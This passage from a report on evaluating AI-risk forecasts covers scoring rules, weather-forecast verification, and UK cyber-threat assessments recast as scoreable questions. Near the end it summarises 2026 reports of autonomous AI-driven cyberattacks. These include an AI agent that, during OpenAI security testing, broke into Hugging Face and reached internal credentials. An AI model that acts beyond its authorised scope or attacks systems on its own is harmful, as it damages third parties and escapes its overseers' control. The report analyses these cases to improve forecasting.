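which is smallest when p is 74%. A forecaster who believes 10% should report 74%.

Fixing each day's weight before the question opens solves this problem. The first two weeks then count for 2/52 even if the question resolves early, and the best report is again 10%. Metaculus does this by giving everyone a score of zero for the days between an early resolution and the planned closing date, so a correct forecast can get a small score, which often puzzles new users.

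Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting platform, was using the improper version when Sempere and Lawsen wrote. Good Judgment told them that it had pointed out the problem during the US intelligence tournament, but other participants voted against fixing it. Its private platform for superforecasters used a proper rule. Sempere and Lawsen doubt that the flaw explains much of the superforecasters' lead over other teams, because that lead was too large.

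A body that publishes forecasts every quarter could avoid most of this by scoring only the forecasts in force on a few dates set in advance. But averaging scores daily gives forecasters more reason to keep up with the news, which is why Metaculus uses time-averaged scores.

### Comparing forecasters who answered different questions

Raw average scores are misleading when forecasters choose their questions. Someone who correctly gives heads a 50% chance on every flip of a fair coin has an average Brier score of 0.25, while a forecaster who correctly gives unlikely events a 5% chance each has an expected average of 0.0475 and may have needed no skill to get it. Sempere and Lawsen show that a forecaster who wants to protect an average of 0.16 should avoid every question with a true probability between 20% and 80%, even if they know that probability exactly. If forecasters did this, an AI risk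 programme would get few answers to its most uncertain questions.

One way to stop forecasters from improving their average by skipping questions is to require everybody to answer everything. Another is to subtract the average score of the other forecasters on the same question from each forecaster's score. This keeps the rule proper, because nobody can influence the others' scores by changing their own report. But if the programme then averages the differences, forecasters still have reason to skip questions on which the group is already confident. When the consensus is 5%, even somebody who knows that the event won't happen can beat the consensus Brier score by only 0.0025.

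Adding up the differences instead of averaging them removes that problem but rewards forecasters for copying the consensus. Suppose two forecasters give 20% and 60%, and a third enters their average, 40%. If the event happens, the first two score 0.40 on average and the copier scores 0.36. If it doesn't, they score 0.20 on average and the copier scores 0.16. The copier beats their average by 0.04 either way without knowing anything about the question. Metaculus hides the consensus for an initial period on many tournament questions to limit copying.

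Reporting improvement as a percentage of a reference forecast's score requires dividing by that score. Gneiting and Raftery warn that this generally makes the scoring rule improper, although the distortion fades as the number of questions grows.

Profits on prediction markets are an even worse measure of accuracy, because they depend on timing and bet size. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov cite an experiment in which six AI models traded with real money for 57 days. The models lost between 16% and 31% on Kalshi, but an average of 1.1% on Polymarket.

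### Weighting questions by importance

A programme may reasonably want a question about a million deaths to count for more than one about a test score. Multiplying a question's score by ten leaves it proper as long as the organisers set the weight in advance. They must not decide afterwards that a question mattered because the disaster happened. If a "yes" counts ten times as much as a "no", a forecaster who believes 5% minimises

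10 × 0.05(1 − p)² + 0.95p²

by reporting 34%.

Organisers can also reduce the weight of questions whose outcomes are likely to be correlated, as Metaculus does in its tournaments. Otherwise five questions about the same model release could decide the ranking. For forecasts of quantities, they can give some thresholds in the CRPS more weight. A programme concerned about very large cybercrime losses could double the weight of thresholds above $50 billion, so that forecasters have more reason to think hard about the upper end.

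### Prizes for the best score

Everything so far assumes that forecasters want the best expected score. When only the winner gets a prize, they want the best chance of coming first, which can require reporting a probability that differs from what they believe.

Witkowski and colleagues describe two forecasters competing for a prize that goes to whoever gets the better Brier score. The first believes an event has an 80% chance, and the second believes it has a 90% chance. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, a 20% chance by that forecaster's own estimate. Reporting 95% instead raises the first forecaster's estimated chance of winning to 80%, because that forecaster now wins whenever the event happens, but it worsens their expected Brier score from 0.16 to 0.18.

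People do this in practice. Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest on Kaggle, a platform for machine learning competitions, to predict US college basketball games. He explained afterwards that he had modelled both the games and his rivals' likely entries, then searched for the entry most likely to win a prize.

Adding more rivals doesn't remove the incentive to misreport. Sempere and Lawsen simulated a five-question contest in which one forecaster knew the exact probability distribution behind every answer and faced 30 less accurate rivals. That forecaster finished in the top three 13.5% of the time when reporting honestly, and 17.3% of the time when deliberately misstating the uncertainty on two questions. The benefit of misstating the uncertainty on a single question shrank considerably after about ten questions.

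Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can make honesty strictly the best strategy if the forecasts and outcomes alone determine the winner. They therefore propose choosing the winner by lottery. With n forecasters, each starts with a 1/n chance of the prize. The organisers score each forecast as one minus its Brier score, then adjust each person's chance by 1/n times the difference between that person's score and the average score of the others. In the example above, the first forecaster expects a 50.5% chance of winning by honestly reporting 80%, and 49.4% by reporting 95%.

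Forecasters have the best chance of winning the lottery if they report their true beliefs, but the lottery picks its winner almost at random. When there are many independent questions, Witkowski and colleagues therefore hold a lottery on each one and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of questions grows, the most accurate forecaster becomes almost certain to win the prize. The method needs a bounded score, so it can't use the log score.

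Such a lottery also needs many questions. Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOMAC*, report that the number of questions required grows slightly faster than the number of forecasters, while in an ordinary contest among honest forecasters it grows only with the logarithm of the number of forecasters. They know of no meaningful competition that has used such a lottery.

Srinivasan and colleagues propose a method that has no random element and scores people against the average forecast of their most accurate peers. They use this average because a single outcome is partly luck. For example, someone who gave 6% to an event with a 5% chance did well even if it happened. In a 2023 contest with 50 questions and 1,683 forecasters, these scores predicted accuracy on other questions better than ordinary scores did. But Srinivasan and colleagues have not proved that the full method makes honesty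 the best strategy. It also seems risky for AI forecasts, because if the leading forecasters all shared a blind spot, the one person who saw the danger would get a bad score for disagreeing.

Metaculus compromises by dividing the prize money among all forecasters with positive total scores, in proportion to the square of each total. It calls this "essentially proper" when there are enough independent questions. AI risk questions may not be independent enough, since one surprising advance could settle a dozen of them. A small expert panel would do better to pay each member according to their own score and not name a winner, because a title such as "best forecaster of 2027" can create the same incentive to exaggerate as a cash prize.

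### Effort and other motives

Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe, but they may have very little reason to do any research. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 20% chance and that a week of research would change this to either 10% or 30%, with equal probability. The expected Brier score would improve from 0.16 to 0.15, the average of 0.09 and 0.21. If the pay is $1,000 times one minus the Brier score, the week's work earns an extra $10 on average. Multiplying the pay by 100 would keep the rule proper and raise this reward to $1,000, but few programmes could afford it. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (2024) notes that forecasters in contests may also spend time on strategy that they could have spent on improving their forecasts.

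A proper rule also doesn't encourage people to explain their reasoning. When forecasters compete, a good explanation helps their rivals. Sempere and Lawsen found that nine of the top ten forecasters on Metaculus had commented on no more than about a fifth of the questions they answered. One top-ten forecaster said they commented less after realising it was better for them not to share. Sempere and Lawsen suggest paying a group according to its joint forecast, so that its members gain by sharing what they know.

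A proper scoring rule also may fail to elicit honest forecasts if forecasters have something else to gain or lose from their reports. An AI company employee who would lose a bonus over an alarming forecast may understate the risk under any scoring rule.

Even the wait for a score can distort a forecast. A forecaster in the top 1% on the platform CSET-Foretell, commenting on a four-year question about antitrust lawsuits against technology companies, wrote that a "yes" would bring "a lot of points". The question could resolve "no" only years later, when the forecaster probably wouldn't care about the score. Questions about whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2035 have the same structure, since they can resolve "yes" at any time but "no" only at the end.

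## Calibration, skill and usefulness in weather forecasting

Meteorologists learned from an argument about tornadoes that readers can judge whether a score is good only by comparing it with the score someone could get without any skill.

### Finley's tornadoes

In March 1884 Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps began forecasting twice a day whether each of 18 districts in the central and eastern United States would have a tornado. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) gives the results of Finley's first three months.

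| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 hits | 72 false alarms | 100 |
| Finley forecast no tornado | 23 misses | 2,680 correct rejections | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley reported the percentage of forecasts that were correct, which comes to 96.6% overall. Two months later G. K. Gilbert pointed out that forecasting "no tornado" every time, which would have missed every tornado, would have scored 98.2%.

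Gilbert proposed giving credit only for hits beyond the number expected by chance. Someone who made 100 tornado forecasts at random would expect 100 × 51/2,803 = 1.8 hits, and Finley had 26.2 more than that. There were 123 cases in which Finley forecast a tornado or one occurred. Gilbert subtracted the same 1.8 from 123, divided 26.2 by the result, and got 22%. The philosopher C. S. Peirce took the share of tornadoes that Finley forecast (28/51), subtracted the share of cases without a tornado in which he forecast one (72/2,752), and got 52%. Someone who always gives the same forecast scores zero on both measures.

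The two measures differ so much because quiet cases were very common, so 72 false alarms hardly affected Peirce's figure. If Finley had raised three times as many false alarms, Peirce's measure would have fallen only to 47%, but Gilbert's to 9%. A government choosing a measure for warnings of AI incidents should likewise first decide how much false alarms matter to it.

Finley did know something about tornadoes. They occurred in 28% of the cases where he forecast one and in only 0.9% of the others. His yes/no forecasts are scored as probabilities of 100% and 0%, which gives a Brier score of 0.034 (lower is better). Always stating the base rate of 1.8% would have scored 0.018. If he had forecast 28% and 0.9% instead, his score would have been 14% better than the base rate's. Nobody knew those frequencies in advance, but the comparison shows that Finley was better at telling dangerous days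 from safe ones than at expressing how dangerous they were.

### Splitting the Brier score

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy found a way to measure these two abilities separately. *Forecast verification*, a reference site by the meteorologists' working group JWGFVR, gives his formula:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution component + uncertainty.

Suppose a forecaster gives probabilities for 100 possible AI incidents. They give 80 of them a 10% chance, and 12 of those happen (15%). They give the other 20 a 60% chance, and 10 happen (50%). The base rate for the whole set is 22%.

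The calibration error is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the observed frequency:

0.8 × (0.10 − 0.15)² + 0.2 × (0.60 − 0.50)² = 0.004.

The resolution component is the average squared gap between each group's observed frequency and the base rate:

0.8 × (0.15 − 0.22)² + 0.2 × (0.50 − 0.22)² = 0.0196.

Uncertainty depends only on the base rate, so the forecaster can't change it:

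0.22 × (1 − 0.22) = 0.1716.

The Brier score is therefore 0.004 − 0.0196 + 0.1716 = 0.156. Someone who answered 22% every time would have scored 0.1716, so the forecaster's skill is 1 − 0.156/0.1716, or about 9%.

Perfect calibration would have raised the skill only to 11%. To do much better, the forecaster would need information that separates the incidents that will happen from those that won't. The person who always answers 22% is perfectly calibrated but can't tell a reader which incidents to worry about. A claim that a forecaster is "well calibrated" therefore means little unless resolution is reported too.

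The 9% skill is also sensitive to a few outcomes. It would have been exactly zero if eight of the 20 likelier incidents had happened instead of ten, and 17% if 12 had happened. JWGFVR warns that skill is unstable in small samples and that rarer events need larger samples.

The choice of reference forecast also matters. Nobody could have known the 22% before the questions resolved. According to Murphy's history of the Finley affair, H. H. Clayton made this objection to Gilbert's measure in 1889 and argued for using the frequency from an earlier period. Meteorologists also compare forecasts with persistence, the assumption that the latest observation won't change. For a question about AI test scores, assuming that the recent trend will continue would be a tougher reference, and a forecaster who can't beat it adds little.

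### Reading a reliability diagram

A reliability diagram plots stated probabilities on the horizontal axis and observed frequencies on the vertical axis. Perfectly calibrated forecasts lie on the diagonal. The forecaster in the example has one point at 10% across and 15% up, which is above the diagonal because the events happened more often than forecast. The other point, at 60% across and 50% up, is below the diagonal because the events happened less often than forecast.

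A horizontal line at the base rate, 22%, shows the result for a forecaster who cannot tell likely cases from unlikely ones. The flatter the plotted line, the smaller the resolution component. Many diagrams add a "no skill" line halfway between the horizontal line and the diagonal. At a forecast of 60%, the "no skill" line is at 41%. The observed frequency, 50%, lies between that line and the diagonal, so these forecasts improved the forecaster's skill even though they were too high.

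The number of forecasts behind each point matters as much as its position, because without it readers can mistake chance for bias. Ten events in 20 forecasts are compatible with a true frequency of about 30% to 70%, and 12 events in 80 forecasts with one of about 9% to 24%. Each range includes the probability stated for that point, so this diagram is weak evidence that the forecaster is miscalibrated.

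### Three senses of a good forecast

Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, distinguishes three ways a forecast can be good. It is consistent if it matches what the forecaster believes, has quality if it matches what happens, and has value if it helps somebody make a better decision.

Outsiders can rarely check consistency. Brooks and Doswell (1996) used Murphy's scheme to analyse a set of weather forecasts, but wrote that they could say nothing about consistency. Proper scoring rules encourage consistency without anyone having to observe it. Some inconsistency is visible, though. Murphy called leaving out uncertainty "an extreme form of inconsistency" (quoted by Brown in *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts*). An official who believes there is a 30% chance of an attack but writes "we do not expect an attack" is also leaving out uncertainty.

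The quality of a forecast does not always match its value. CAWCR, an Australian weather research centre, gives the example of forecasting clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which is accurate but useless. It also describes a model that predicts isolated thunderstorms in the right region but the wrong spots. That forecast would score poorly on most standard measures, but it could be very useful to a forecaster warning the public.

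### When to act on a forecast

The cost-loss rule connects a probability to a decision. Let protection cost C, and let it prevent a loss of L if the event happens. If the event has probability p, protection saves pL on average. It is worth buying when pL is greater than C, which means when

p > C/L.

A hospital group might receive a monthly forecast of the chance that AI-assisted hackers will break into its records. If extra monitoring costs $200,000 a month and would prevent a $4 million loss from a break-in, the group should buy it whenever the forecast is above 5%. Monitoring saves $320,000 on average when the chance is 8%, but only $80,000 when it is 2%. US intelligence analysts would call an 8% chance "very unlikely", and a manager who read those words might well decide not to buy the monitoring.

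Different users have different thresholds, so the same forecasts can help one and hurt another. Suppose five organisations use the 100 forecasts from the earlier example. Each incident costs $1 million unless the organisation has paid for protection, which always works. Without the forecasts, an organisation knows only the 22% base rate, so it either buys protection every time or never does.

| Cost of protection as a share of the loss | Total cost using the base rate | Total cost using the forecasts |
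|---|---|---|
| 5% | $5.0 million (always protect) | $5.0 million |
| 12% | $12.0 million (always protect) | $14.4 million |
| 18% | $18.0 million (always protect) | $15.6 million |
| 30% | $22.0 million (never protect) | $18.0 million |
| 55% | $22.0 million (never protect) | $23.0 million |

The organisation with the 12% threshold loses money because it trusts the 10% forecasts and goes unprotected, but those incidents happen 15% of the time. It would have done better with a forecaster who said 22% every time and got a worse Brier score. Murphy warned that the relation between forecast quality and value is nonlinear, and that value may even fall when one measure of quality rises. The organisation with the 5% threshold gains nothing from the forecasts because it protects itself whatever they are. It needs a forecaster who can identify cases with a risk below 5%, and users who fear a catastrophe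 need one who can do the same for a much lower threshold.

Meteorologists measure this with relative economic value, which is the saving from using the forecasts as a share of the saving from perfect ones. The organisation with the 30% threshold saves $4 million out of a possible $15.4 million, or 26%. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) lists relative economic value among the measures that researchers have used for thunderstorm forecasts. A body that forecasts AI risk could publish it for several thresholds, so that a hospital and a ministry could each look up the value for their own threshold.

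### A daily bulletin of storm risk

The Storm Prediction Center, part of the US National Weather Service, publishes maps of the risk of severe thunderstorms, called convective outlooks. These are close to what an AI risk bulletin could be. According to the center's *SPC Convective Outlooks* (2026), forecasters each day issue the map for the current day five times, the maps for the next two days twice each, and the maps for days four to eight once.

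The maps have five named levels of risk: marginal, slight, enhanced, moderate and high. Behind them are probabilities that a tornado, damaging wind or large hail will occur within 25 miles of any given point. Since early 2026 the forecasters have also graded how intense the storms would be if they occurred. A published table converts the two judgements into a level. This is the table for tornadoes:

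| Chance of a tornado within 25 miles | Below intensity level 1 | Intensity level 1 | Intensity level 2 | Intensity level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Marginal | Marginal | Slight | Not used |
| 5% | Slight | Slight | Enhanced | Not used |
| 10% | Slight | Enhanced | Enhanced | Enhanced |
| 15% | Enhanced | Enhanced | Moderate | Moderate |
| 30% | Enhanced | Moderate | High | High |
| 45% | Enhanced | Moderate | High | High |
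| 60% | Enhanced | High | High | High |

Unlike a rating of "high" in most AI risk assessments, these levels let the reader look up likelihood and severity separately.

The centre also gives readers base rates. A 15% chance of a tornado sounds low, so an earlier version of *SPC Convective Outlooks* (Grams and Bunting, 2020) compares it with a normal chance of 1% for the same place and day. The current version states how often each risk level appears somewhere in the country. "High" appears on two or three days a year, and "moderate" or above on about 14.

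When forecasters draw no risk area for days four to eight, they must choose between two phrases. "Potential too low" means that the chance of severe storms seems very unlikely to reach 15%. "Predictability too low" means that severe storms may be possible, but forecasters can't tell whether or where they will occur. AI risk assessments could use both phrases. Readers often can't tell whether a risk is missing because the authors thought it was small or because they couldn't estimate it.

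A weather forecast can report how many people are exposed to a hazard alongside the hazard's probability. The Storm Prediction Center's *Jun 26, 2025 1630 UTC Day 1 Convective Outlook* (2025) gave a 15% chance of damaging wind across 136,900 square miles and listed the area's population as 27,073,324.

The Storm Prediction Center's forecasts are scored against storm reports. Local offices of the National Weather Service file the reports, and the centre combines them into a preliminary database, as Carlson describes. NIU's *SPC (Modified) Practically Perfect Forecast Verification Information* turns the preliminary reports into daily maps that outsiders can compare with the outlooks. The centre also has its own verification database, which Dean, Thompson and Smith (2018) combined with records of storm types in *Relating Convective Mode Information to SPC Tornado Outlook Verification* to study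 which kinds of tornado the forecasters predict well.

The most thorough public check is by Herman, Nielsen and Schumacher, in *Probabilistic Verification of Storm Prediction Center Convective Outlooks* (2018). They scored eight years of same-day outlooks and a little over four years of those for the next two days. Many meteorologists regard these forecasts as the gold standard, yet their skill over the base rate for the place and time of year was modest:

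| Forecast | Skill |
|---|---|
| Wind, same day | 9.3% |
| Hail, same day | 7.6% |
| Tornadoes, same day | 4.9% |
| Any severe weather, day 2 | 5.5% |
| Any severe weather, day 3 | 2.8% |

One extra day of lead time halved the forecasters' skill. They also underestimated the chance of tornadoes. Where they gave a 5% chance, a tornado occurred more than 10% of the time.

Part of the low skill comes from the map format, which lets forecasters draw lines for only a few fixed probabilities and counts everywhere outside the lowest line as zero. When Herman and colleagues assumed that the probability changed smoothly between the lines, the skill for wind rose from 9.3% to 13.0%. The centre's forecasters evidently knew more than the fixed probabilities let them express, as did the superforecasters whose numbers Friedman and colleagues rounded. A bulletin on AI risk should publish the underlying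 probabilities along with any named levels.

Even here, publishing the forecasts did not guarantee that anyone would score them. The centre had kept a public archive since 2003, but Herman and colleagues still found that much about the outlooks' quality was unknown. An AI risk bulletin would need a budget for scoring from the start.

Daily practice also does not always produce visible improvement. Herman and colleagues found no trend in skill from 2009 to 2016, though skill tended to be higher in years with more storms. Hitchens and Brooks (2014), using a different method and a longer period, found that skill rose continually between 1999 and 2011.

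### How far the analogy carries

Weather forecasters' methods work partly because they forecast every day, the physics stays the same, many people observe the outcome, and no adversary is trying to outwit the forecasters. AI risk forecasters have each of these advantages only in part or not at all.

The centre's forecasters must issue forecasts every day for thousands of places, whereas a quarterly bulletin with 50 questions about AI would take five years to collect 1,000 answers. The bulletin could collect them faster by asking the same question about many companies, countries or industries, but the answers would often share a cause, such as the release of one powerful model. If the 1,000 questions came in groups of 20, and scores within a group had a correlation of 0.3, they would contain about as much information as 149 independent questions (1,000 / (1 + 19 × 0.3)). That is enough to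 detect a badly miscalibrated forecaster, but it may not be enough to show which of two good forecasters is better.

Because the physics of storms is stable, Herman and colleagues could use storm frequencies from 1982 to 2011 as the reference for forecasts made up to 2016. A base rate for AI incidents may be out of date within a year, which makes forecasters look skilful when they have only noticed the change. Suppose the frequency of some incident doubles from 10% to 20%. A forecaster who says 20% every time, without distinguishing between cases, has a skill of 6% over the old base rate, which is more than the centre achieves for tornadoes. The reference can be based on recent trends instead of old averages, and recent scores should count for more than old ones when readers decide whom to trust. Neither adjustment helps much with an abrupt change that doesn't follow from any earlier trend.

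The difference between observing weather and observing AI incidents is partly one of degree. Finley relied on more than 800 reporting stations and complained that they were too few. Modern verification still treats an unreported storm as one that never happened. Definitions also change. In January 2010 the National Weather Service raised the minimum size of severe hail from 0.75 inches to 1 inch, and the number of reports fell considerably. Herman and colleagues therefore scored each forecast under the definition in force when it was issued, and an AI bulletin could do the same when a regulator redefines a "critical safety incident".

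The larger problem is that many AI incidents, unlike hail, are visible only in a company's logs. Repeated outside tests and audits of randomly chosen logs could supply observations, as weather stations do for weather forecasts. A bulletin could also settle each question provisionally at the deadline and finally a year later, to leave time for discoveries like the false police tip that Anthropic found after 72 days.

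A tornado doesn't change course because of a forecast, but people can react to forecasts of AI risk. A criminal who reads that hospitals are poorly protected might attack one, and a company might delay an announcement to avoid resolving a question. One feature of the storm outlook is worth copying: it forecasts tornadoes rather than deaths, so people can take shelter without making the forecast wrong. Forecasts of attempted cyberattacks would have some of the same protection, since better defences would stop more attacks from succeeding but would not necessarily reduce the number of attempts. This would not fully solve the problem, because a record of predicting last year's hackers may be a poor guide once they change their methods.

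The analogy therefore supports copying the outlook's format much more strongly than it supports expecting any particular level of skill. Fixed issue times, published conversion tables and a named source of evidence would work for AI. But experts with all four advantages beat the base rate by only 5% to 9% on same-day forecasts, so we can't assume that an AI risk panel will beat it a year ahead.

### Checking AI weather models

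Some of the weather forecasters' advantages are weakening as they adopt AI models, which learn from past weather instead of solving the equations of physics. Bröcker, Driscoll and colleagues (2026) argue in *Verification of AI–based environmental forecasting systems* that these models need at least as much checking as conventional ones, and probably more.

A conventional model conserves mass because its designers built that in, so if it fails to, they know there is a mistake. An AI model may conserve mass in every test and still fail to do so in unfamiliar weather, because it has only learned the pattern. Bröcker and colleagues also note that most evaluations cover a few years at most, which is short compared with the timescales of the atmosphere.

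Storm Ciarán, which hit Britain and western Europe in November 2023, shows how a good overall result can hide a dangerous error. AI models generally got the storm's track right but underestimated its wind speeds. They would have scored very well on track, but people deciding whether to close a port needed to know the wind speed. AI models also tend to smooth out extremes, although Bröcker and colleagues report that some newer ones do this very little.

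It may be circular to train a model on one score and then evaluate it on the same score. This concern applies to AI systems that forecast AI risk, if their developers train them to get good Brier scores on ordinary questions. Such a system could score well on average and still be poor at recognising the few cases that matter most.

Objective scores don't prevent selective reporting either. Bröcker and colleagues point out that forecast providers have an incentive to choose the measures, variables and periods that make them look good. They want models tested on criteria where the models do badly, but admit that these are hard to find and that finding them often depends on experts looking at the maps. An AI risk bulletin could fix its measures in advance and pay somebody outside the forecasting team to review the worst misses one by one.

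## British assessments of AI threats rewritten as forecasts

Few AI risk assessments are written to be scored, but other people can sometimes turn their claims into forecasts afterwards. British assessments are good candidates because they define words such as "unlikely" numerically.

*The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, which the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published in January 2024, looked two years ahead. The NCSC's next assessment, in May 2025, covered the period to 2027. The UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, from October 2023, covered many more risks in less detail.

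### The dated judgements

The table lists the main judgements that have a date, with the midpoint of the yardstick's band for each term.

| Judgement | Made in | Term and midpoint | Can anyone settle it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers will release larger, better language models by 2025 | October 2023 | Almost certain, 97.5% | As written |
| Open-source models will be more capable than the leading commercial ones by 2025 | October 2023 | Highly unlikely, 15% | After rewriting |
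| AI will fully automate computer hacking by 2025 | October 2023 | Unlikely, 30% | After rewriting |
| AI will increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks over two years | January 2024 | Almost certain, 97.5% | After rewriting |
| Easier access for novice hackers will contribute to the ransomware threat over two years | January 2024 | Likely, 65% | No |
| Everyone will have access to AI for cyber defence by 2027 | May 2025 | Remote chance, 2.5% | As written |
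| AI will shorten the time between the disclosure of a flaw and attacks on it by 2027 | May 2025 | Almost certain, 97.5% | After rewriting |
| Fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks will exist by 2027 | May 2025 | Unlikely, 30% | After rewriting |
| AI will increase attacks by improving existing techniques, not by creating new ones, to 2027 | May 2025 | Highly likely, 85% | After rewriting |
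| Critical systems will become more vulnerable by 2027 if defences lag or stay the same | May 2025 | Realistic possibility, 45% | No |
| Keeping pace with frontier AI will be critical to cyber resilience for a decade | May 2025 | Almost certain, 97.5% | No |

Two of the judgements can be settled as written, but hardly anyone would have bet against either. For example, a single organisation without AI defences is enough to show that access to them isn't universal.

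Even the deadlines are unclear. In January 2024 the NCSC wrote both "over the next two years" and "to 2025", which suggests that "to 2025" meant the end of that year. "To 2027" would then mean 31 December 2027. But its press release of May 2025 referred to the next two years, which end in May 2027, and some readers would take "to 2027" to mean 1 January 2027.

### Missing baselines, measures and conditions

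The word "increase" needs a baseline, and the 2024 assessment doesn't give one. The agency could have used at least three counts. In the year to August 2026 it received 1,831 reports of cyber attacks, gave support in 337 cases and rated 80 as nationally significant, according to Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*. If more firms reported minor attacks while serious ones became rarer, the number of reports would rise even as the number of nationally significant cases fell.

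In its leading judgement of May 2025, the agency said AI would almost certainly keep making "elements" of cyber attacks "more effective and efficient". A forecast would need a measure of "more effective", since a phishing email could be more effective because more people click on it, fewer filters catch it or it takes less time to write. As worded, the judgement could hardly be wrong, because an improvement in any one element of an attack would make it correct.

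The 2024 assessment also has a table of how much AI will help different attackers, on a scale from "minimal uplift" to "significant uplift". The scale has no units. In the row for malware and other tools, the entry for the most capable states is "realistic possibility of uplift", which describes how likely the uplift is, while the other entries describe its size.

The 2025 judgement about critical systems applies only "assuming a lag, or no change to cyber security mitigations". If attackers get into more power stations, many people would take that as evidence of a lag, so the condition isn't independent of the outcome. Some defences have certainly changed and others haven't, but the assessment doesn't specify which ones matter. Even if a judge could settle the question, a forecast of 45% gets a Brier score of 0.30 if the event happens and 0.20 if it doesn't, so neither outcome would hurt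 the agency's score much.

The 2024 assessment assumes "no significant breakthrough in transformative AI", and its glossary defines transformative AI as an advanced system with a transformative impact on society. People could argue for years about whether that had happened. A measurable version could use the AI Security Institute's tests. On 1 December 2026 the NCSC published the blog post *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that the post followed news that two AI models had solved the institute's hardest hacking test. An assumption such as "no model solves this test before 2026" would have been easy to check. It would also have held, because the models solved the test after the assessment's two-year period had ended.

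### Did attacks increase?

In January 2024 the NCSC judged it almost certain that AI would "increase the volume and heighten the impact" of attacks. That claim could become:

The forecast probability is 97.5% for the question "Will the FBI record more than $10.3 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime for 2025?" The FBI's annual report will determine the answer, and the question is void if the FBI makes a major change to what it counts.

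The $10.3 billion figure is the total for 2022, the latest available to a question writer in January 2024. Total losses equal the number of attacks times their average cost, so they reflect both volume and impact. They are a rough measure of these because they come from one country and leave out most espionage. The total for 2025 was nearly $21 billion, so the question resolves "yes", with a Brier score of 0.0006.

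That is nearly perfect, but it doesn't show that the agency was right about AI, because the FBI's total can rise for other reasons. The 2024 assessment doesn't address this problem. According to its final paragraph, a rise in attacks "will indicate that threat actors have been able to effectively harness AI". The agency was therefore predicting that AI would cause a rise and planning to treat any rise as evidence of AI, even one caused by a new ransomware gang that used no AI.

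A version closer to what the agency meant would ask three named investigators whether losses in 2025 would have been at least 10% lower without AI. Nobody appointed such a panel, so that version has no score.

Later statements that the forecast came true don't help much in scoring it. The NCSC (2024) wrote in its annual review that criminals were "using AI to increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks", which repeats the forecast's wording in the present tense. ISMS.online's *Where AI threats are heading and what to do about them* refers to "many of the NCSC's predictions" coming true, but that is a looser standard than a score.

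Better evidence came in November 2026, when the agency reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). This report can count only towards the 2025 assessment, which also predicted more attacks, because the two years covered by the 2024 assessment ended in January 2026, more than seven months before the rise began.

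Even for that assessment, the answer would have depended on when somebody checked and whom they asked. On 3 November, experts had not yet observed a rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered flaws, as Martin (2026), in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports. Three weeks later the agency announced its marked rise. Google, meanwhile, had counted 22 exploited zero-days in August, compared with an average of eight a month in 2025. (A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about.)

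The agency could make the next forecast easier to settle by counting attacks in which investigators find known AI hacking tools. Its November report names six such tools, including Artex, Cairn and PentAGI, and describes their activity as easy to detect. The count could start with the few hundred incidents a year that the agency helps to handle. It would become less reliable if later tools were harder to detect, which the agency warns could happen.

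### Fully automated attacks

In May 2025 the agency judged that the development of "fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks" was unlikely to 2027, and added that skilled attackers would need to remain in the loop. Several cases in 2026 came close to what it had called unlikely or matched it:

- In July the security firm Sysdig described a ransomware operation, which it named JADEPUFFER, where nobody directed individual steps once the attack was under way. The AI agent got in through a known flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, according to Campus Technology's *Cybersecurity Researchers Identify First Fully Autonomous AI-Driven Ransomware Attack* (2026).
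- An AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and reached some internal data and credentials. There was no hostile attacker. Moyo (2026), in *AI agent turns rogue in landmark cyber attack*, reports that it happened during security testing by OpenAI.
- Researchers at Palo Alto Networks described a campaign whose operator sent the AI one instruction over the messaging service Telegram. The AI decided that its first target was unpromising, compared ten families of software and chose another, according to UT Austin's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own*.
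- A system of several AI agents attacked Taiwanese government infrastructure with "minimal human steering", in the words of SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* (2026). Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed the incident.
- In November Google reported on a system it called exploit_agent, which Russian-speaking hackers used against French websites. It compares the code of popular software before and after a security update, works out what flaw the update fixed, writes an attack and launches it. Google's analysts believe this was the first attack with no human in the loop at any stage, according to Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*.

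A broad rewriting would be the question "By 31 December 2027, will a government, or one of ten security companies named in advance, report a break-in at a real organisation in which nobody directed the AI after starting it?", with a 30% probability of "yes". Google would be on almost any such list, so the question resolves "yes" and the agency scores 0.49.

But the agency wrote "advanced", so a strict rewriting could also require that the AI exploit a zero-day and that the victim be a government or an operator of critical infrastructure. None of the five cases clearly qualifies. JADEPUFFER used an old flaw, exploit_agent started from published updates, and the Taiwan case involved some steering, though it was described as "minimal". If no qualifying case turns up by the deadline, the forecast will score 0.09.

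Both versions are reasonable. The broad one fits the agency's statement that people would need to stay in the loop, and the strict one gives more weight to "advanced". A third reader might focus on "development" and count a system that works only in a laboratory. The AI Security Institute's test might then be enough for a "yes".

The same assessment also includes the judgement "Technical surprise is likely". The early arrival of automated attacks counts against the previous judgement but supports this one, which would score 0.12 at 65%, the midpoint of the range for "likely". A forecaster who makes both judgements is partly protected from a bad score whatever happens.

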